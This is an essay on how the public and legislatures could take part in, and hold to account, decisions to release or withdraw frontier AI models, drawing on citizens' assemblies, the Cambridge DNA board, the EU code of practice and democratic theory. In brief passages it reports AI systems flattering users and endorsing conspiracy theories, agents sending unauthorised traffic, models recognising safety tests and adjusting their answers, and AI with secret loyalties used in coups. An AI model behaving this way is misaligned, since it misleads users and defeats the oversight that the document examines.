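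OpenAI's researchers, helped by an AI model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Their caution was fair, because they considered dangers that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still named collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback on how models behave. Collective alignment was not part of the company's procedure for releasing Astra or withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

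Meta's community forums gave participants more time to learn. They used deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Meta and researchers at Stanford University ran a forum on generative AI in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that sound human or remember earlier conversations, as long as users know. A forum in 2024 asked people in five other countries about AI agents, and in 2025 the Stanford researchers began a wider project with several companies, including Meta and Microsoft. These projects also concerned how AI products should behave. Meta treated the results as advice, and no forum is known to have changed the date of a release.

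### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly usually meets for several days or weekends and writes its own recommendations. In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised one on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by sex and by age from 16 upwards. According to the centre's report, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, 40 people chosen by lot made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control. A separate survey of 734 residents also informed the report. The proposals are addressed to policymakers and civil society, and the centre has no power to carry them out.

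A University of Edinburgh report recommends that the UK government set up a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI, according to DDI's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The recommendation came from a meeting in March 2026, which the University of Edinburgh School of Informatics' *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* calls a "stakeholder assembly". Participants came because of their work or interest in the subject, so the meeting was not itself a citizens' assembly.

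Even an assembly with a president's backing may have limited influence. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. Elected politicians are entitled to disagree with an assembly, but participants need to know beforehand whether they are making a decision or giving advice.

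### The Cambridge board on recombinant DNA

Cambridge, Massachusetts, once let residents judge whether potentially dangerous research should go ahead. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. The laboratory needed the second-highest of four levels of containment, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected. On 7 July the city council called for a three-month halt to research at the two highest levels, and later extended the halt.

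The city manager appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board of eight residents. The chair, Daniel Hayes, was a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. Other members included a physician, a nurse, a structural engineer and a community activist. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. They met about twice a week for four months, starting in late August. They visited laboratories, questioned scientists on both sides and held a mock trial in which opposing experts challenged each other.

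In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required. It wanted better training for laboratory staff, checks for escaped organisms and a community representative on each institution's safety committee. On 7 February the council turned the main recommendations into an ordinance, the first American law on recombinant DNA research. The ordinance created a city biohazards committee and banned research at the highest containment level. It also made the federal guidelines, which otherwise applied only to federally funded research, binding on every laboratory in Cambridge.

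The board shows that lay people can study a technical danger for months and reach a workable compromise, although some scientists had expected them to vote for a ban out of fear. The absence of a serious accident since then doesn't prove that the board's extra safeguards were necessary, because the original fears may have been exaggerated. The board was also asked only about public health, not the wider ethical dispute over genetic engineering. A question about one model's hacking ability could be similarly narrow.

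Cambridge had two advantages over a government considering a frontier model. Nearly all the evidence was public, and the universities could wait. Seven months passed between the council's first vote and the ordinance, and an AI company might release several new models in that time. The city manager appointed the board's members, so residents had to trust those choices. But the board only advised the elected councillors, who made the final decision and could be voted out.

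### Drafting the European code of practice

Governments more often consult the public through written comments. An agency publishes a draft, anyone can object, and the agency decides what to change. In multi-party drafting, participants comment on several drafts and sometimes meet the people writing them. The EU used both methods for the AI Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

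Nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the code, including developers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. A separate consultation received almost 430 written submissions. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, led four working groups and wrote the text. Work began on 30 September 2024 and went through three drafts before the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

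Developers had closer access than most participants, because the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the experts. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies an unfair advantage. The AI Office had a practical reason to hold the workshops, because developers know what their staff can carry out, and a voluntary code is of little use if none of them signs it. But people who would live with the risks also have relevant knowledge, and they had fewer chances to share it with the drafters.

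The treatment of discrimination was one of the most disputed changes. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers must assess. The third moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- large-scale cyberattacks
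- harmful manipulation

It still tells developers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Civil rights groups saw the change as a serious weakening. The timing doesn't prove that the developers' workshops caused the change, since the drafters also had to decide which dangers were specific to the most capable models.

The code comes closer to release decisions than the company trials do. A signatory must define in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, and must not put a model on the market if its risk exceeds that level. But each company chooses its own level, so the participants helped design a procedure for setting thresholds but didn't set any. Companies could also decline to sign, as Meta did, or sign only the chapter on safety and security, as xAI did.

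### Thirty days and secret evidence

Most forms of participation take longer than the 30-day federal review of a model, although much of the time goes into finding participants and teaching them the subject. The table below shows how long each method took in an actual case and what it could do in a review.

| Method | Time in practice | Usable within 30 days? | Secret evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
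| Public comment | Six weeks for Microsoft's 2026 draft code of conduct | Only in a shortened form | No, because anyone can take part |
| Deliberative poll | A few days of discussion after months of preparation | Only with people recruited earlier | Difficult with hundreds of participants |
| Citizens' assembly | Nearly nine months for the French climate convention | No | Possible for a small group, but not usual |
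| Appointed citizens' board | Four months in Cambridge | No, unless it already exists | Possible if members accept a duty of secrecy |
| Multi-party drafting | More than nine months for the European code | No | No, because competitors take part |

Ordinary people already handle secret information in American courts. Federal grand juries, groups of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime, hear evidence in secret and must not reveal it. Jurors in national security trials can see classified material without a security clearance. A small panel of citizens could hear a summary of a model's test results on similar terms. It wouldn't need the details of an unfixed security flaw to judge whether the danger justified delaying the release.

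The jury comparison also has a weakness, because grand jurors depend heavily on what the prosecutor shows them and usually agree to the charges. A citizens' panel that heard only from a developer or a security agency would be in the same position. The panel would need an adviser with access to the full results and no stake in the launch. Even then, the rest of the public would have to trust the panel's judgement without seeing the evidence.

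Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that an assembly decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they kept within those limits. It would not diagnose technical incidents, since that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. Xiyue also considers assemblies well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept.

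### A standing panel that sets thresholds

A permanent panel could apply this idea to releases. Suppose a future model can break into well-protected systems without human help. The panel could recommend how long such a model should stay with trusted partners, which kinds of organisation should receive it first, and what evidence would justify a wider release. It would use public evidence and have months to hear from security experts, hospitals, small businesses and developers. The legislature could then write the recommendations into law, and testers would check each model against them within the 30 days. The test questions could stay secret even though the rules were public.

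Standing panels already exist in other fields. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has operated since 2019. It picks subjects for temporary citizens' assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. The regional parliament must explain why it rejects any recommendation. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants and does not regulate frontier AI, so its experience is better evidence of how to organise such a panel than of whether one could judge a dangerous model.

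Rules made in advance may also not cover the next danger. Anthropic's policy, for example, had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos. A standing panel would have to revise its thresholds regularly, and officials would still need a limited power to stop an unexpected danger. Panel members might come to see the subject much as developers do if they served for years, but the panel would lose their knowledge if they left after a few months. Replacing part of the panel every six months or so would be a reasonable compromise.

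### When participation becomes paperwork

Agencies often consult the public at length and then carry on as planned. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that record-keeping helps explain why. An agency decides beforehand how it will record the public's contribution, such as by counting meetings or sorting comments into topics. It can easily record a request for better data security, but a demand not to use the system at all fits none of its categories and is more likely to go unrecorded. Their evidence comes from 22 documents about government technology in three American places.

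**Allegheny County, Pennsylvania**, has used an algorithm since 2016 to score the risk to children when somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect. The county said community engagement had been a priority and cited six meetings. The participants named in its evaluation were mostly officials, service providers and advocates. None of the documents lists families scored by the algorithm as participants or includes their objection that it treats poverty as a sign of danger.

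Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents later argued against it at council hearings, but the council extended the contract in 2020. A 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, except in emergencies. The police decide what counts as an emergency.

**Oakland, California**, gave residents more power. Its council can approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made participation more effective there:

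- The law gave the council the power to refuse before any particular proposal came up.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology.
- The city reviewed its use every year.

Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents they had requested.

Three cases cannot show how common the problem is, and none of them involved a frontier model. A simpler explanation for the Detroit vote is that councillors heard the objections but gave more weight to residents who wanted the police to have every available tool, so the objectors lost the vote without being ignored. Pandey and Saxena's explanation is more convincing for Allegheny, where the affected families were missing from the official account altogether.

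Cambridge broadly met the four conditions in 1977. The council had the power to refuse, the board was independent of the universities, research stopped while the board considered it, and a city committee kept overseeing the laboratories afterwards. The company trials on AI met none of these conditions. Their sponsors chose the questions, interpreted the answers and could ignore them. An AI panel would need at least a legal right to see relevant records and a decision-maker who is obliged to answer its recommendations.

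### Reports from users after release

Some problems become visible only when millions of people use a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them too much. It had endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The complaints had an effect because they were easy to illustrate and spread quickly on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that a failure that affects a small group, or is dull to read about, might never get that attention.

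One proposal is a permanent system in which people report problems with a particular AI product. An administrator would collect the reports, look for patterns and take an agreed action when the evidence reached a certain level. For a chatbot, that might mean investigating the problem or returning to the previous version. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer can act fastest but may ignore bad news. An outside body is more independent but has less information and cannot change the model.

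Existing systems show why somebody must study the reports together. The American vaccine-reporting system helped researchers establish that a heart inflammation linked to COVID-19 vaccines mainly affected younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from studying them as a whole.

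Reports also have predictable gaps. Some groups complain more than others, and a rise in reports may reflect publicity instead of a worse product. People who use a model to plan a cyberattack will not report that it worked, and victims may not know that AI was involved. The rare disasters that worry officials most may happen before anyone files a report.

User reports would be most useful for identifying ordinary harms and deciding whether to widen a staged release. Before opening a model to everyone, a developer could publish the number and types of problems the first users reported, and a standing panel could decide what level of complaints should delay the wider release. For a model with published weights, the same reports could only be used to warn users and influence the next release.

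## What insulation costs in legitimacy and accountability, and how to lower the cost

Citizens' panels and user reports can inform release decisions, but executives or officials would still decide. Defenders of this arrangement usually say a small group knows more than legislators or voters. Democratic theorists have good objections to that argument. Defenders can reply that the group gets good results, or that it works for an elected president, but both replies depend on voters finding out what the group decided.

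### Knowing more and having the right to rule

Political scientist Robert Dahl conceded in a 1953 essay, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". In his later book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he asked whether experts should therefore take over. He used "guardianship" to mean permanent rule by a small group with superior knowledge and public spirit.

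Dahl (1985) argued in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, that nuclear experts have only part of the knowledge they need. Choosing targets, or deciding whether to retaliate against enemy cities after losing one's own, is a moral decision. A career in weapons planning gives nobody special skill in making such decisions, and Dahl thought it might even dull their moral sense.

He also doubted that experts are better at choosing between risks, and borrowed an example from psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A flu epidemic will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice depends on a person's attitude to risk. In experiments, most people chose the certain programme, but most chose the gamble when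 researchers worded the same outcomes differently, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

Release decisions involve similar choices. Testers can estimate how likely a model is to help with a serious attack, and how many security flaws defenders could repair if they had the model first. But they can't determine from their training how much risk the public should accept in return for those repairs or for faster medical research.

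Dahl's argument applies only partly to the small groups that decide on AI, because his guardians would keep their power until a revolution removed them. He treats the abuse of delegated power as a serious but separate problem. The US commerce secretary acts under a statute that Congress can change. AI executives are harder to classify because nobody delegated release decisions to them. Congress could still regulate those decisions.

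The philosopher David Estlund concedes more to the experts than Dahl does. He argues in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that even if experts know best, it does not follow that they should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, people would have to settle whether Catholic doctrine is true before they could say whether Catholics may govern everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only when people with a wide range of reasonable views can accept the claim to expertise.

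An institute that measures whether a model can break into a bank's network might pass Estlund's test, because people who disagree about politics can still accept a measurement. A committee that decides how much danger the benefits justify would find it much harder to pass.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who was arguing for giving economists more power, replied in the same Cato Unbound exchange (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan adds that objections like Estlund's would also defeat the case for democracy. This is a difficulty for Estlund's general theory. But unlike rule by experts, majority rule gives each voter an equal say and lets the losers try again at the next election.

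Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, calls deference blind in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) when a citizen has no reason to think the people she defers to will decide as she would if she had the relevant information. A citizen who knows nothing about hacking can still sensibly defer to an agency that shares her priorities. Choosing the smartest expert doesn't help if, for all she knows, his priorities are the opposite of hers.

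*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* objects that deference to technical experts isn't blind, because citizens can justify it by saying that experts know more. That is a good reason to believe experts' predictions about a model, but not to trust their priorities. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, points out that no law can win everybody's full agreement, and looks for acceptable positions between that and blind deference. Lafont does not demand full agreement either. For AI releases, published criteria would provide some of this middle ground, since citizens could compare an agency's priorities with their own without seeing any test results.

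### Good results and an elected president

Good results are a strong reply to these theorists. If Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos let banks repair dangerous flaws, their customers benefited even though nobody had asked them. Legitimacy that comes from results is called output legitimacy, and it is hard to establish when the public can't use the model. Developers and officials could make it easier by publishing figures such as the number of flaws that trusted partners repaired before general release.

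Federal officials also have a claim to authority that no AI executive has, because they serve an elected president. That is a reasonable answer to Estlund's question about what makes somebody boss, and Chief Justice Roberts used similar reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Voters in 2024 knew nothing about Mythos, but no electorate can foresee every decision a government will face.

The president's mandate is a weaker argument for secret decisions. The June export-control order had a named author, and once Anthropic disclosed it, voters could blame or credit the president. The framework for reviewing unreleased models stayed secret through the midterm elections, so nobody could vote for or against its terms. The Constitution also bars Trump from being elected again, so voters can punish only his party. Lafont argues that free consent cannot make up for this kind of ignorance. She compares it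 to citizens authorising a dictator while keeping the right to remove him later. They would still not be governing themselves in the meantime.

The president's election may give his officials a right to decide, but it doesn't justify hiding the decision from members of Congress, who also have mandates from voters.

### Four arrangements graded

In *Six Dimensions of Strain*, Rost grades accountability on a four-point scale. An arrangement is "strong" if information, debate and consequences all work, with an independent forum and a record of enforcement. It is "adequate" if all three are present with limited gaps, "strained" if at least one is badly impaired, and "failing" if at least one is missing. Rost did not grade the export-control letter or the federal review. The new grades in the last column apply his criteria to whoever makes the release decision.

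| Arrangement | Information | Debate | Consequences | Rost's grade | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety committee | Test results, but no regular account of the committee's decisions | No outside body regularly questions members | Fines for breaking a published framework; state attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's 2025 terms | Failing, for laboratories' voluntary commitments | Strained for OpenAI, failing elsewhere |
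| Export-control letter of June 2026 | Anthropic disclosed the order; officials gave it only verbal evidence | None while the order lasted; a House hearing in July | No court ruling; Congress could threaten the bureau's budget | None | Failing while in force, strained afterwards |
| Secret voluntary review | Government withheld the framework and its messages about partners | No public comment; officials need not answer legislators' letters | A court can order disclosure, but rejected partners have no appeal under the order | None | Failing |
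| European Commission's powers over frontier models | Commission must give reasons, but keeps business secrets confidential | Parliament can question commissioners | EU courts can cancel a recall or fine; Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission | Strained, for the entire AI Act | Adequate on paper |

The two European grades measure different things. Rost mainly assessed how well companies answer to regulators. He found that the AI Act relies heavily on companies assessing themselves, and that only three of 27 member states had named both required national authorities by early 2025. The new grade measures how well the Commission itself can be held accountable for a recall. It could fall if the Commission uses its powers and the courts then take years to hear an appeal.

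OpenAI's grade is the most debatable of the new ones. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can ask whether its safety committee still has the powers the company agreed to in 2025, so they are a forum of sorts. Anyone who thinks a forum must also be able to question individual releases would grade OpenAI "failing" as well.

Rost finds that the power to stop a system is easier to build than real accountability to the people it affects. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the model works, but people need some understanding of a decision before they can challenge it. He grades the UK AI Security Institute "adequate" for accountability and "failing" for its power to correct or halt a model. By contrast, the American export-control letter took two models offline within hours, but nobody outside the government could test the reasons for it.

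### The practical costs

Secrecy can hide a mistake until outsiders suffer from it. The United States put several separately aimed warheads on each of many missiles. Dahl recalls that critics warned the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did, and that the Pentagon later proposed returning to single warheads. He adds that in 1982 the centre responsible for warning North America of an attack still had no reliable emergency power supply. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* describes a much graver case, the French nuclear tests in Polynesia, where secrecy contributed to thousands of civilians being exposed to radiation.

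Insiders can also misjudge what they see. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Outsiders might have missed it too, but they would have had no launch to protect and less reason to assume the traffic was harmless.

Unpublished rules make favouritism easier and false accusations of it harder to disprove. The Cato Institute finds that the June order did badly on whether people could know the rules and adjust their conduct beforehand, and it sees serious doubts about whether officials had clear authority. Rozenshtein similarly calls the letter "standardless". Both judgements date from the first days of the dispute, but the government has still not published its evidence. A developer that cannot predict the next order may decide that friends in the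 administration will help it more than better safeguards.

Industry can more easily capture a body that the public cannot watch. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss an outside checker and who pays its pension. A developer that hires its own evaluator can do both. Public funding removes that dependence, but evaluators may still hope for a later job at a laboratory.

The effect on public trust is harder to measure. John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, complained in a passage Dahl quotes about scientists who claimed more certainty than they had. He warned that this led people to distrust experts even when the evidence was overwhelming. Many Americans trusted neither party on AI in 2026, but the polls do not show how much of this distrust came from secrecy.

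At worst, insulation could let a small group use AI to escape control altogether. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

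Staged release deliberately gives some organisations access before others, and choosing those partners in secret makes it harder to notice who is gaining power. There is no public evidence that anyone attempted a coup using such access in 2026, and dozens of organisations had access to Mythos. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several independent bodies. That would be a reason to include Congress's own technical staff among the first users, alongside banks and security firms.

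### Remedies and what they give up

*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concludes that nuclear war is too fast and destructive for democratic control, but that democracies could bring much more of their nuclear policy under it. A similar division makes sense for AI. Officials may need to stop a model within hours, but legislators can set the rules months earlier and judge the decision afterwards.

Statutory thresholds leave officials less room for favouritism. Rost finds a useful precedent in the FDA's rules for AI medical devices, which let a manufacturer agree with the FDA in advance on a set of permitted changes. Any other change goes back for review. A frontier developer could update its models on similar terms. But fixed rules can miss a new danger, and a fixed test is easier to game. Rost cites evidence that frontier models recognise safety tests with almost 80 percent accuracy and adjust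 their answers.

Written reasons would help a developer correct factual mistakes. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government could still withhold classified evidence, and the court did not say that the decision was wrong. But writing reasons takes time, and even a careful summary may reveal how the government learned of a weakness.

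Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every important decision gets an entry before anyone acts on it. The entry records:

- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
- who decided
- whether anyone can still stop or reverse it
- what happened afterwards, added later

An outside supervisor would read the whole entry, and the public would see a summary without the challengers' names. Officials could classify an entry's contents but not its existence. With such a register, the public would have known by late June 2026 that the government was clearing trusted partners, even if their names stayed secret.

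The register also has drawbacks. People who must sign their decisions may choose whatever is easiest to defend, much as a surgeon can improve his record by turning away very sick patients. Attackers may also learn from the entries where a system is weak, and lobbyists may learn whom to pressure. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the proposal.

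The register should also record decisions not to act. Swiss bank supervisors had worried about Credit Suisse for years but had not used their strongest powers by the time it collapsed over a weekend in 2023. If the register covered only withdrawals, officials could avoid scrutiny by letting every model through.

Classified briefings would let elected members see the evidence itself. US law already allows the president to limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. After a similarly restricted briefing on an NSA surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff. Briefings on AI would therefore need to include technical staff with security clearance. Voters would also have to accept that a member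 who learned something alarming could not tell them about it.

Delayed publication helps people judge officials, though it comes too late to change their decisions. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studied what happened after members learned in 1993 that the public would read their words. Less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also became more reluctant to disagree, and the better preparation seemed to outweigh the reluctance. AI models become outdated quickly, so a one-year delay might be enough for most records, with a longer delay for records of flaws that nobody has repaired.

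A panel that hears appeals could include lay members, who would have no career in the industry to protect. They would need time to learn the subject, and experts might dominate them. Lafont also warns against asking the public to defer blindly to citizens chosen by lot, since other people have no more reason to expect to agree with them than with experts. Giving lay members a few seats and the right to publish a dissent would reduce the need for such deference, because they would not decide alone.

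A fast appeal can work even when the evidence is secret. In an emergency, the US attorney general may begin surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Judges hearing an appeal over an AI model should therefore also hear from someone who can challenge the evidence. The drawback of a fast appeal is that judges must rule on difficult technical questions within days.

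Orders that lapse unless somebody confirms them put pressure on officials to justify themselves, but a confirmation vote is of little use if it comes after everyone has adapted to the order. Under English public-health law, emergency regulations expire after 28 days, not counting long breaks in Parliament's sittings, unless both houses approve them. Ministers issued the first national COVID-19 lockdown rules on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May, 39 days later. By then, ministers had amended the rules, and MPs could only accept or reject them.

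### A hypothetical emergency withdrawal

The table compares the events of June 2026 with a hypothetical law that lets the commerce secretary withdraw a hosted model immediately but then sets three deadlines.

| Day | What the hypothetical law requires | What had actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary issues the order and enters it in a public register | 12 June: the letter arrives, and Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
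| 3 | The secretary gives written reasons, with secret evidence in a separate annex | 15 June: Anthropic has received only verbal evidence |
| 14 | A judge or panel decides whether the evidence supports the order | 26 June: listed organisations regain Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays offline |
| 30 | The order expires unless a forum chosen by the legislature confirms it | 12 July: the controls have already been over for 12 days |

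The day 3 deadline would probably have made the biggest difference. The secretary would have had to explain how a rule about military intelligence justified cutting off every foreign user. Anthropic could have used a written description of the jailbreak to test rival models and sent the government the results. The four House members who wrote to the secretary on 18 June would have had answers to some of their questions by 15 June.

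By day 14, a panel could have asked the government's testing centre to repeat Anthropic's comparison independently. If the centre had confirmed that rival models could do the same things, the panel might have restored Fable 5 on 26 June, five days before it returned. Or it might have upheld the order. Either way, later developers would have had a reasoned decision to consult, perhaps including an answer to whether using a model counts as an export. Customers could have submitted evidence, and so could people who wanted the model kept offline.

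The secretary could still have avoided a ruling by lifting the order on day 13. The law could require the panel to publish its opinion anyway, which federal courts generally cannot do once a case is moot. But the president could probably dismiss the members of a panel that had power to overturn the order, while federal judges have life tenure. A good compromise would be to have judges rule on orders still in force and an advisory panel report on those that had ended.

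The 30-day expiry would not have directly affected the order, which lasted only 18 days. It might even have prolonged the suspension if officials had come to see 30 days as the normal length. The law would also have to stop the secretary from reissuing the same order on day 31 without new evidence.

Choosing which body should handle confirmation is difficult in the United States. A congressional committee could not do it alone, because the Supreme Court has ruled against legislative vetoes. Congress could require a joint resolution with a guaranteed vote, or give the decision to a court. A joint resolution would be more democratic, but a dangerous model could go back online if Congress deadlocked or was in recess. A court would judge the evidence more reliably but would be less suited to deciding how much risk the country should accept.

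Even with these deadlines, Anthropic would still have disabled both models for everyone on 12 June, and businesses would still have lost about two weeks of work. The law would also not have applied to informal requests like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Strict deadlines for formal orders might lead officials to make more informal requests, unless the law also required them to enter each request in the register.
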